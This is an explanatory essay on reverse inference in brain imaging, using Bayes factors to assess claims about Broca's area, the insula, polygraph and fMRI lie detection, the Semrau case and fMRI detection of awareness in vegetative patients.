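| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
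| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions were more selective, as expected if neighbouring patches of brain do different things. Suppose one patch is active in 40 per cent of language comparisons and 4 per cent of others, which gives a Bayes factor of 10. A neighbouring patch responds to any difficult task and is active in 20 per cent of both, which gives a factor of 1. If the two respond independently, at least one will be active in 52 per cent of language comparisons and about 23 per cent of others. The Bayes factor is therefore only about 2.2 for an instrument that cannot distinguish the patches. Averaging the signal across both patches similarly dilutes the evidence.

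The atlas region that researchers often equate with Broca's area is about 20,000 cubic millimetres, two and a half times the volume of Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube. Many reverse inferences have therefore used regions too large to be very selective.

Broca's area seems to contain language regions next to regions that respond to difficulty in general. In the experiment reported in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area* (2012), people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and after each one said whether a particular word had appeared in it. Made-up words made the task harder, so the researchers took voxels that responded more to them as candidates for a general response to difficulty, and voxels that responded more to sentences as candidates for language. They then tested both groups of voxels with mental arithmetic, working memory and other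 tasks, and found regions of both kinds within Broca's area.

Most imaging studies also average the brains of many people, which blurs the patches further because their positions vary from person to person. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *The extended language network*, located language areas separately in each of 772 people by comparing brain responses to sentences and to made-up words. To test whether these areas responded more to language than to a demanding task without words, they also had 489 of the people memorise positions on a grid. Most of the areas they found outside the classic language regions responded more to language, and the extended language-selective network took up only about 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter.

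The Bayes factor of 2.3 therefore depends on how Broca's area is measured, and better measurements can find tissue that is far more selective. But one memory task is a narrow test of selectivity, since an area that doesn't respond to grids might still respond to music or gestures. The method also needs a preliminary scan of the same person doing a known language task, which someone interpreting an existing scan may not have.

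### Whether "language" is the right category

Locating brain activity precisely won't help much if the mental process is labelled wrongly. BrainMap sorted cognition into broad categories such as attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, space and time, with a few subdivisions. Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match how the brain organizes cognition, and argued that strong reverse inference would first require a detailed catalogue of mental processes, which he called a cognitive ontology.

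A selective region can look unselective if researchers test for a process that doesn't match the one it carries out. Suppose, for illustration, that Broca's area handles sequences of any kind, and is active in 80 per cent of experiments that involve sequences and 5 per cent of those that don't. If 60 per cent of language experiments and 20 per cent of others involve sequences, the area will be active in 50 per cent of language experiments and 20 per cent of others. Activity there then gives a Bayes factor of 2.5 for language and 16 for sequences. A researcher who searched the database only for language could wrongly conclude that the area was unselective.

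One proposed remedy is to describe each region's function more abstractly. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* discusses a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that one team had assigned to recognising written words. The region also becomes active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or read Braille. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested that its function was "sensorimotor integration". That description would fit every case in which the region was active, so activity there would establish with certainty that sensorimotor integration was taking place.

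Klein objects that almost the whole cortex integrates sensation and movement in some sense. He compares Broca's area to a piston in a diesel truck, which usually drives the wheels but helps to slow them when the engine brake is on. A description broad enough to cover both jobs would also fit every other part under the bonnet. In Bayesian terms, a process that occurs in nearly every task already has a prior close to 1, so we learn almost nothing by detecting it.

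Researchers also confuse tasks with the processes they are meant to engage. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Using this label, in a paper or a database, implies that the task isolates working memory, but the task may also change how people direct their attention or how frustrated they become.

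Researchers can at least test the labels. Klein describes a study in which Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the brain activity associated with four supposed components of mental control. Three were fairly distinct, but the fourth, task switching, was much harder to tell from the rest, which suggests that it may not be a separate process. Such a test can show that two labels overlap, but researchers still have to think of any better labels themselves.

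### Love, attention and the insula

Lindstrom's claim that people love their iPhones involves an even vaguer category. He wanted to find out whether phones were addictive, like alcohol or cocaine, according to a passage quoted in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging* (Yarkoni, 2011). *In Love With Your iPhone* (Liu, 2011) quotes his conclusion that there were no classic signs of addiction in the brain, and that his subjects responded to their phones as they would to a partner or relative. He therefore drew two reverse inferences, one from the absence of a signal and one from activity in the insular cortex.

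The neuroscientists who replied had objected that the insula is not selective. In the uncut version of their letter, Poldrack and the others added that some of them had made the same point about a similar article in 2007, and criticised the newspaper for printing extravagant claims that had not gone through scientific review.

Yarkoni's alternative explanation, that people were paying attention, weakens the case for love even more. In a passage that Nyhan quotes, he says he would be surprised if any picture or sound presented to people in a scanner did not strongly activate the insula. The insula may be active in a third of all imaging studies, but it could be active in close to 100 per cent of those that suddenly play a ringtone. The Bayes factor for love would then fall from at most 3 to about 1, so the scan would provide no evidence of love.

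### Comparing two explanations at a time

The philosopher Edouard Machery recommends choosing between specific explanations, such as love and attention, whenever researchers use reverse inference. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, his 2014 proposal drops the prior probabilities and asks only which hypothesis makes the observed activity more likely:

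likelihood ratio = P(activity, if process A is engaged) ÷ P(activity, if process B is engaged)

Poldrack's Bayes factor is also a ratio of this kind, but its denominator covers every experiment without language, while Machery's covers only one rival theory. Suppose one theory is that people solve a puzzle by talking to themselves, and another is that they picture the pieces. If Broca's area were active in 19 per cent of experiments on language and 3 per cent of experiments on visual imagery, activity there during the puzzle would favour the first theory by more than 6 to 1. It wouldn't matter that the area also responds to music or arithmetic, because neither theory involves them.

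This is a good answer to the objection that brain regions have many functions, and it doesn't require choosing a prior. Del Pinal and Marco Nathan defend a similar use of reverse inference and argue that it can work even when psychologists' theories are only partly developed.

The ratio doesn't show that either theory is probable. If people solve the puzzle by silently counting, activity in Broca's area may still favour self-talk over imagery, even though both theories are wrong. To decide how confident to be in self-talk, a researcher needs the prior again. Machery's method therefore suits an experiment that only has to choose between two theories. It is less useful for working out from a scan what a person was doing, because the list of candidates is long and probably incomplete.

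### Selectivity within one task

Florian Hutzler kept Bayes' rule but changed which experiments to include. He argued that if people are known to be reading, a region's selectivity should be judged from reading experiments alone, leaving out studies of pain or music. Poldrack and Yarkoni give an example of a claim this could support: during a reading task, a certain pattern of activity implies that people are decoding the spelling of words.

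Comparing only reading experiments can give a much higher Bayes factor than using the whole database. Suppose a region is active in 60 per cent of reading experiments that require people to decode spellings and in 10 per cent of those that don't. The Bayes factor for decoding within reading is then 6. If the region is also active in half of all experiments on faces and tools, a calculation across the whole database will give a much lower figure.

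Poldrack accepted the analysis in his 2013 reply. He had already noted in 2006 that the prior depends on the task, and he and Anthony Wagner had made a related argument about the left frontal lobe in 2004. But he objected that researchers seldom use reverse inference this way. They usually turn to it when they don't know what to expect from an unfamiliar task, so they have few earlier experiments from which to calculate selectivity within that task.

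Restricting the calculation to one task can also weaken an inference. For example, the insula may be active in almost all experiments that present sudden sounds. Hutzler's method is more accurate whether it strengthens or weakens an inference, provided that researchers can decide what counts as the same task. Klein points out that one task can be described as reading the word "dog", reading an alphabetic word, or just reading. Few experiments fit a narrow description, but a broad one brings back the unrelated experiments that Hutzler wanted to leave out.

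### From regions to networks

Poldrack suggested in 2006 that sets of connected regions might be more selective than single ones, and research on Broca's area gives this some support. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, pooled imaging studies to find which regions were active alongside it. These regions formed a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes for functions specific to language, but included frontal and parietal regions that respond to many demanding tasks for functions that language shares with other kinds of thinking. Activity in both Broca's area and the temporal lobe is therefore better evidence of language than activity in Broca's area alone.

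Activity in a second region strengthens the inference only to the extent that it adds new information. Suppose Broca's area has a Bayes factor of 2.3 and a temporal region has one of 3. If the two respond independently of each other, both when language is being processed and when it isn't, the combined factor is 2.3 × 3 = 6.9. If each region is active exactly when the other is, observing both is no more informative than observing one. Regions in a network tend to be active together, so multiplying their separate factors will usually overstate the evidence.

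Klein thinks a brain region's activity should be interpreted in the context of its network, just as what a piston is doing depends on valve timing and ignition. His main example comes from research on moral judgment, in which Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people considering dilemmas. Some were personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. From differences in a few regions, they inferred that emotion was more involved in some dilemmas than in others. Poldrack regarded this as one of the better-supported reverse inferences because response times seemed consistent with it. People took longer to call a personal act appropriate than inappropriate, and the pattern was reversed for impersonal dilemmas.

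Klein found that the regions active in moral decisions, taken together, resemble the set people use to imagine themselves in someone else's place. He suggests that different dilemmas make different demands on this one network, and that the scans do not show separate routes for emotion and deliberation. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) draws on Klein's criticism to argue that the problem of reverse inference undermines the brain evidence for Greene's theory, because the regions involved serve too many functions.

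Inferring from networks instead of single regions reduces the ambiguity, but this network also has more than one use. Its activity would not establish whether a person was making a moral judgment or just imagining a friend's point of view. Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that pattern decoding alone does not solve the problem of reverse inference either.

### What Neurosynth counts

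Poldrack's search covered 749 papers sorted by hand. In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a much larger and more automatic database. Its software copies the coordinates of brain activity from published papers and records which terms each paper uses more than about once per thousand words. According to *Individual differences in wellbeing are supported by separable sets*, the version released in July 2018 held 507,891 coordinates from 14,371 studies.

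For each voxel and term, Neurosynth compares how often papers that use the term report activity in that voxel with how often other papers do. It can then rank thousands of terms by how strongly they are associated with a location. This answers the complaint that researchers judge selectivity from whichever earlier studies they happen to remember. Luke Chang and colleagues used it on the insula and confirmed that nearly every kind of task activates the front part. The terms most specifically associated with that part concerned switching between tasks and holding back responses.

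However, Neurosynth classifies papers by the words they use, so a paper that often mentions pain counts as a pain study whether its volunteers felt pain or watched someone else feel it. Poldrack and Yarkoni acknowledge that the software cannot reliably tell an increase in blood flow from a decrease. Calzavarini and Cevolani add that it does not distinguish between types of memory. Neurosynth therefore improves the estimate of selectivity for the labels researchers already use, but does not solve the category problem.

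Base rates are another difficulty. Neurosynth assigns every term a prior of 0.5, so a Bayes factor of 4 always gives a probability of 0.80. But pain appears in only about 3.5 per cent of the studies and memory in 16 per cent. With those frequencies as priors, the same factor gives a probability of 0.13 for pain and 0.43 for memory. These aren't the right priors for a particular person in a scanner either, since how often scientists write about pain depends on what interests them and what they can get funded.

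These problems were central to a 2015 dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain that responds to pain, conflict and many difficult tasks. Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the region is selective for pain, and that pain is the only one of these processes that can be reliably inferred from its activity. They relied on z-scores, which measure how clearly an association differs from zero.

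Yarkoni first objected in a blog post, then answered Lieberman and Eisenberger's defence at length in *Still not selective*. A z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. If a region is active in 12 per cent of 5,000 papers that use a term and 10 per cent of 5,000 that don't, the z-score is about 3.2, which looks impressive, but the Bayes factor is only 1.2. Yarkoni also objected that the main analysis compared pain with just three other groups of terms. This objection is weaker, because Lieberman and Eisenberger had also ranked pain above each of more than 3,000 other terms. He concluded that activity in the region reveals "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study.

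Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, and point out that neuroscientists have not agreed on how to rank explanations. Some use the Bayes factor and others the final probability, which can produce different rankings. Suppose activity has a Bayes factor of 4 for pain and 2 for memory. The activity raises the odds of pain more, but with Neurosynth's base rates the probability of pain is 0.13, against 0.28 for memory. The Bayes factor is the right measure for claims about what a region is selective for, but inferring what a person was experiencing requires the final probability, and on that question Yarkoni has the better case.

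### Reverse inference as a source of hypotheses

Calzavarini and Cevolani treat reverse inference as abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. Peirce's example was finding fossil fish far inland and supposing that the sea once covered the land. Abduction has a strong form, which accepts the best available explanation as probably true, and a weak form, which only picks out an explanation worth testing. Lieberman and Eisenberger used the strong form, which fails if the true explanation is not among those considered.

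The weak form survives most of the objections because it requires much weaker evidence. Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to look for functions of the striatum that earlier research had overlooked. They found that one part of it was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which neuroscientists had usually assigned to the cortex. A modest Bayes factor is enough to justify a new experiment, which can test the idea by manipulating memory directly.

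Weak abduction can suggest new categories. Sarah Genon and colleagues found that part of the premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement, was associated with long-term memory, imagining scenes and deception. They proposed that all three depend on a common process for handling sequences. This proposal responds to Poldrack's worry about labels, but Klein's complaint about vague functions could apply to it until someone works out which tasks should not involve the process.

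Recent studies often use Neurosynth without calculating the probability of any mental process. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (2026) correlated a brain map with the maps for 25 terms and ranked the results. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (2026) did much the same, citing the difficulty of reverse inference. For activity common to both kinds of moral task, the terms it selected included "moral". Neurosynth builds its map for that word from earlier papers about morality, so the match shows that the new map resembles the old ones but is weak evidence about which processes moral judgment involves.

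*NiCLIP* (2025) replaces word counts with a language model. Trained on more than 23,000 neuroscience articles, it matches text with brain activity. It worked best with full articles and, as Poldrack's argument about categories would predict, a carefully organised list of tasks and mental processes. It accurately identified tasks from maps averaged over groups, but had trouble with the noisier maps of individuals, which a researcher would need to infer what a particular person was thinking.

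## Detecting lies from arousal, response times and brain scans

Police and security agencies want to know whether one particular person is lying, so they cannot average over a group as most brain imaging studies do. They are also trying to infer an intention, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead someone. A false statement can be an honest mistake. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* also discusses "sophisticated deception", in which people deceive by telling the truth because they expect the listener not to believe it.

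Without instruments, people are poor at spotting lies. They are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026). *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) traces the search for a physical sign of lying to China in about 1000 BC, where suspects had to chew dry rice and spit it out. Fear reduces saliva, so a suspect who struggled seemed more likely to be lying. Researchers now agree that no bodily response is unique to lying. Every method therefore depends on comparing a person's response with a baseline, and on how often truthful people respond in the same way.

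### The polygraph

The polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The idea is that lying makes people afraid of being caught, and this fear arouses the body. In the comparison question test, the most widely used format, the examiner asks about the crime and also about common misdeeds, such as speeding. If the suspect responds more strongly to the questions about the crime, the examiner takes this as a sign of lying.

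But an innocent suspect can also tell which questions matter, and may be terrified of failing. The psychologist Paul Ekman used the term "Othello error" for mistaking a truthful person's distress for a sign of lying, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress as proof of her guilt. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, adds that truthful people may respond like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

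The review drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, most of which used mock crimes in laboratories. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people with no training in defeating them. It also concluded that the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in real investigations, because laboratory tests are more uniform than real ones and examiners in field studies often knew the other evidence in the case.

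Agencies also use the polygraph to screen employees when no particular crime is under investigation. To show what this involves, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth-teller 90 per cent of the time. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails:

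| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

Under the sensitive setting, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees fail, which gives a Bayes factor of 5. Failing the test therefore raises the odds that an employee is a spy from 1:999 to only about 1:200. The strict setting has a Bayes factor of about 51, far above the usual threshold for strong evidence, but about 95 per cent of the people who fail are still innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass.

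Passing the strict test also does little to show that an employee isn't a spy. The proportion of spies is 1 in 1,000 among all employees and still about 1 in 1,245 among those who pass. The National Research Council warned that agencies that trusted the polygraph too much might relax their other precautions.

The same test would look excellent in a criminal investigation where half the suspects were guilty. A suspect who failed would be 83 per cent likely to be guilty at the sensitive setting and 98 per cent likely at the strict one. The National Research Council found that, across the plausible range, the base rate affects the number of false accusations far more than the test's accuracy or setting does. Success in police work is therefore poor evidence that the polygraph is suitable for screening.

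Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. The review recommended that agencies treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. It accepted that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does. Screening job applicants also requires inferring what they will do from what they have done. Even if a polygraph correctly showed that an applicant had lied about taking drugs, it would not show that they were likely to become a spy.

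Supporters of the comparison question test now claim it is at least 90 per cent accurate. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2018) disagreed after reviewing the research published since 2003 in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They concluded that the quality of the studies had changed little and that the earlier findings still stood. Some countries nevertheless admit polygraph results as evidence, including Poland, Japan and the Czech Republic (*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, 2026).

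### How much longer it takes to lie

Other methods look for mental effort instead of fear. A liar usually has to remember the truth, hold it back and say something else, which should take longer than answering truthfully. Suchotzki and colleagues tested this by combining 114 studies in which a total of 3,307 people lied and told the truth in timed computer tasks. In the 90 studies with usable averages, lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average than true answers.

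The review expresses the size of the effect as

d = average gap between a person's lies and truths ÷ standard deviation of that gap across people

It found a d of 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for missing studies with weaker results. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. If the gaps between each person's lying and truth-telling times follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means about 85 per cent of people are slower on average when they lie.

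This does not mean that response times would catch 85 per cent of liars, because the experimenters calculated the gap using knowledge an investigator lacks, namely which answers were lies. People also differ in their normal speed. One person might take 700 milliseconds to tell the truth and 815 to lie, while a slower person takes 900 to tell the truth.

The review contains enough information for a rough estimate of how much this matters. In most kinds of task, people's average times for lying and for telling the truth had a correlation of about 0.88, so those who were slow at one were usually slow at the other. If both sets of times are equally spread out, the gap measured against ordinary differences between people is

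1.05 × √(2 × (1 − 0.88)) ≈ 0.51 standard deviations

A randomly chosen liar would then be slower than a randomly chosen truth-teller only about 64 per cent of the time. This figure applies to averages over many answers, and a single slow answer is much weaker evidence.

Investigators can account for differences in speed between people by comparing how quickly a suspect answers the relevant questions and other questions. The two sets must be equally familiar, difficult and upsetting, because emotional words can also slow people down. Making the task harder does not seem to help. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) found that extra mental load slowed truthful answers and narrowed the gap in response time between them and lies.

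The effect also seems to vanish in conversation. An earlier meta-analysis of interviews, by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, found a d of only 0.02. Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that the timing was too crude, since researchers often used a stopwatch and timed only a few answers, and that people were not asked to respond as fast as possible. Police interviews have the same limitations, so police can infer very little from a pause before a suspect's answer.

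In most of the computer tasks, the experimenter also told people when to lie. The extra time therefore reflects the effort of giving a false answer on instruction, and leaves out the decision to deceive someone. That decision may follow a different pattern. In experiments where people can earn money by cheating, they lie more when they are tired or rushed, which suggests that honesty sometimes takes more thought. (Researchers have looked for a similar cost in language models told to lie, by counting their reasoning tokens.)

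### Brain scans and the effort of lying

Brain scans usually show more activity in parts of the frontal lobes when people lie than when they tell the truth, but Suchotzki and colleagues note that these regions are also active in other complex tasks. Inferring deception from this activity therefore raises the same problem as inferring language from activity in Broca's area.

*Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection* (Langleben, Hakun and Seelig, 2021) cites laboratory studies in which pattern-recognition software detected deception in individuals with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But software can achieve high accuracy by detecting something other than lying. In a 2005 experiment, Langleben's group asked volunteers to deny having one playing card and admit to having another. The group used the scans to distinguish individual lies from truths 78 per cent of the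 time, and Christos Davatzikos and colleagues reached 88 per cent by applying machine learning to the same data. But volunteers answered "yes" only when telling the truth, and only about once in every ten answers, so the software may have detected an unusual button press instead of a lie. The design also distorted response times so badly that Suchotzki and colleagues left the experiment out of their analysis.

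Attention and memory can also cause the software to make errors. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues had three people each pick a number and then watch a series of numbers in the scanner. Frontal and parietal regions responded more to the chosen number when people lied about it, but also when they just looked at it. Matthias Gamer and colleagues found that a banknote and a playing card that people had memorised activated regions associated with lying, although nobody had to lie or tell the truth about them.

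Lying in these experiments also tends to be harder than telling the truth. Feng, Hung and Hsieh, in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, point out that a scan may therefore detect effort rather than deception, so they designed tasks in which lying and telling the truth were equally difficult. A truthful account of something painful might take more effort than a rehearsed lie.

Studies that instruct people to lie have a further problem. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* explains that people who lie because an experimenter told them to don't have to decide whether to be honest, and usually have nothing to gain by lying. They are also cooperative and face none of the consequences a criminal suspect would. Their brain scans may show what is needed to produce a false answer, but are weak evidence about what happens when someone chooses to deceive.

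### Separating deception from selfishness

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) let people choose whether to lie. In each round, a participant in the scanner saw two ways of dividing money with another player, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The other player chose between them without seeing the amounts, relying on a message from the participant about which option would earn the other player more. Participants could earn more by lying, and they lied in about 55 per cent of rounds.

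The researchers trained software on the brain activity of all but one of the 33 participants and tested it on the person left out. Given one image averaged over that person's lies and another averaged over their truths, the software correctly identified the lies 78.8 per cent of the time. This is easier than an investigator's task, because the software compared two averages and one of them was certain to come from lies. When it compared single rounds, it scored the lie higher than the truth only 56.6 per cent of the time.

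Lee's group tested the same software on a second game with the same payoffs, in which participants could say only which option they would prefer the other player to choose, so a message could be selfish but not a lie. The software still distinguished selfish messages from generous ones 69.7 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 78.8 per cent in the first game. Much of what looked like a sign of lying was therefore a sign of selfishness, or of something else the two games had in common.

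The researchers next tried to remove the shared signal. The software multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results. If b is the list of weights and C describes how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the second game, the corrected weights are

b − [(C · b) ÷ (C · C)] × C

The correction subtracts the part of the weights that tracks selfishness. Afterwards, the software could no longer predict selfish choices in the second game, but it still scored 56.0 per cent on single rounds of the first. It could also distinguish lies from selfish but honest messages, though with only 53.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

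The experiment is some of the best evidence that brain activity contains a signal related to deception itself, because participants chose to lie and the control game ruled out an obvious alternative explanation. But the signal was very weak, and the control game ruled out only processes that both games involved. Some of the remaining signal could still come from, for example, discomfort about making a false statement.

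### United States v. Semrau

Companies were selling brain scans as lie detection well before this experiment. One customer was Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose two companies arranged psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of fraudulently charging the US government's health programmes for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. Semrau said that the billing codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith, so the case depended partly on what he had intended several years earlier.

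*United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the appeal court's opinion, describes how Steven Laken, head of the company Cephos, scanned Semrau's brain in 2009. On-screen instructions told Semrau to lie or tell the truth when answering questions such as whether he had used a billing code to cheat Medicare. The first scan, about the codes, indicated that he was not being deceptive, but the second, about charges for a particular test, indicated that he was. Laken blamed fatigue and repeated the second scan two weeks later, and it then indicated that Semrau was not being deceptive.

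Laken told the trial court that studies had found accuracy rates of 86 to 97 per cent, but conceded that one of his own, published in 2009, had found 71 per cent. In that study, the scans flagged every volunteer who had committed a mock act of sabotage, but also 67 per cent of those who had not. A positive result therefore had a Bayes factor of only about 1.5, and would raise a 50 per cent probability of guilt to 60 per cent.

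Laken tried to explain away the unfavourable scan by citing a figure which implied that the method correctly identified truthful people only 6 per cent of the time. If that figure were right, an honest man would also be very unlikely to pass two scans out of three, as Semrau did. A statistician testified at the hearing that Laken's error rates were based on almost no data and did not apply to Semrau's scans.

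The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence. Under the rule on expert testimony, it held that nobody had adequately tested the method on real accusations, where the truth is often impossible to establish independently. Semrau was 63, whereas the volunteers in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50, and none of the studies discussed in court had repeated a scan after an unfavourable result. The court also upheld the exclusion under a separate rule, which weighs the value of evidence against the risk of misleading a jury. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) considered the decision right given what was known at the time.

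Some problems would have remained even with a more accurate scanner. Laken agreed that the results covered Semrau's answers as a whole, so Semrau might have lied on some important questions and still passed. He also acknowledged that a scan could show only whether Semrau believed his answers at the time of the test. A person who had persuaded himself that he had acted in good faith could pass even if he had meant to cheat years earlier. *fMRI and Lie Detection* notes that a false statement based on a faulty memory may produce no sign of deception. The jury, which never heard about the scans, convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on the others it considered.

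### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test avoids much of this difficulty by asking whether a person recognises a detail of the crime. *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* gives the example of a stolen blue Porsche. An examiner asks a suspect who denies knowing about the theft whether the car was a white Bentley, a green Mercedes, a blue Porsche, a yellow Ferrari or a black Jaguar. A stronger response to the Porsche suggests that the suspect recognises it. People tend to react to something significant among unimportant alternatives, a reaction psychologists call the orienting response.

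Many researchers consider this test better founded than the comparison question test because the wrong answers provide a proper baseline. A frightened but innocent suspect may react strongly to every car, but has no reason to react most strongly to the right one. Examiners can therefore calculate the chance of a false result. With five equally plausible alternatives, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the correct detail. If the examiner asks six independent questions, the chance of that happening on four or more is about 1.7 per cent.

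Suchotzki and colleagues report laboratory accuracy for four versions of the test, as the chance that someone who knows the details will respond more strongly than someone who doesn't:

| Signal | Accuracy | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 82% | 981 |
| Skin conductance (sweating) | 85% | 3,863 |
| Electrical brain response | 88% | 646 |
| fMRI | 94% | 134 |

The brain measures have higher reported accuracy, but far fewer people took those tests. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* (2025) includes a study of ten people's electrical brain responses to faces, which reported a median accuracy of 81.9 per cent. All of these methods, like the polygraph, depend on the person's cooperation, and people can make them less accurate by deliberately interfering.

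According to *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures*, examiners in Japan carry out about 5,000 concealed information tests a year, and one field report found that none of the innocent people tested were wrongly incriminated. Elsewhere, police more often prefer the comparison question test, partly because they can use it for almost any accusation. A concealed information test requires details that the culprit would remember and an innocent suspect would not know. This usually rules out using it to screen employees for spies, since there may be no known act of espionage to ask about. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, describes a "searching" version, in which investigators try to discover details they don't know from the responses of a group of suspects, for example to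 uncover a terrorist network.

Even a correct result shows only that the suspect recognises something. A suspect who recognises a stolen Porsche may have taken it, seen somebody else take it or read about it in a newspaper. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019), in *It's a match!?*, consider what to do when some details of a crime have leaked. If the public knows that a robber escaped in a car, examiners can ask about the make instead. This protects innocent people who have followed the news, but the robber may not remember the make.

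## Finding awareness in unresponsive patients with brain scans

After a severe brain injury, some patients are in a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times, with open eyes, but show no sign of awareness. Doctors diagnose the condition by looking for behaviour, such as squeezing a hand on request, so they can miss a patient who is aware and may be trying to respond but cannot move. Researchers have used brain scans to find some of these patients, and this is probably the most useful reverse inference anyone has drawn from blood flow.

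### Imagining tennis

*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Adrian Owen and colleagues, 2006) describes fMRI scans of a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state five months after a road accident. The researchers asked her to spend 30 seconds imagining either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home, and then to rest. Activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, after the tennis instruction, and in the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places, and parietal and premotor regions after the walking instruction. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers. Owen's group concluded that she was aware and was deliberately following the instructions.

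Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, a paper on the ethics of treating such patients, raises the same doubt and adds that the scans did not show a conscious decision to cooperate.

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, gave three reasons for rejecting the explanation that the patient's brain had responded automatically to the words. Automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds, but her brain activity lasted the full 30 seconds and stopped when she was told to rest. It also appeared in regions associated with the imagined tasks rather than in those that process words. Finally, they scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as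 "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in the same regions.

The timing is the most convincing of these, because a brief reaction to a word should fade well before 30 seconds have passed, even with the slow BOLD signal. The argument from regions is weaker, because automatic responses to words can also involve motor areas. Owen's group itself cited an experiment by Olaf Hauk and colleagues, which found that just reading action words such as "kick" activates parts of the motor and premotor cortex. The control sentences are also weak evidence, since the results come from one person with an uninjured brain, who might react to words differently from the patient.

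Nachev and Husain wanted proof that the brain activity could not occur without the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Owen and colleagues replied that this would take an infinite number of experiments. They were right that nobody can meet that standard. A Bayes factor requires much less, but it does need an estimate of how often the activity appears when nobody is following an instruction, and one volunteer is too few to provide it.

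### Answering yes or no

Martin Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave the two tasks to 54 patients. Some were in a vegetative state and others were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Five patients produced the expected activity. Doctors examined these five again at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three but none in the other two.

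The researchers then asked one of the five, a 22-year-old man, yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking through his home for the other. His brain activity matched the task for the correct answer on five of six questions and matched neither task on the sixth.

This experiment is much stronger evidence against automatic responses than the control sentences are. The instructions mentioned both tasks whatever the true answer was, so the words alone could not explain why the man's brain activity matched the task for the correct answer. If the two patterns had appeared at random, there would have been a 1 in 32 chance of all five readable answers being correct. The result therefore has a Bayes factor of up to 32 in favour of the man answering rather than the patterns being random. His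 doctors still could not communicate with him at the bedside.

### Why the design works

The supplementary motor area is active during many real and imagined movements, so nobody could tell from an unlabelled scan that a person was imagining tennis. Owen's group could interpret the activity because they had chosen the task and knew in advance where activity should appear and when it should start and stop. There were also few other explanations for the activity, since the patient was lying still and hearing those instructions. If she was not following them, it was probably either noise or an automatic response to the words.

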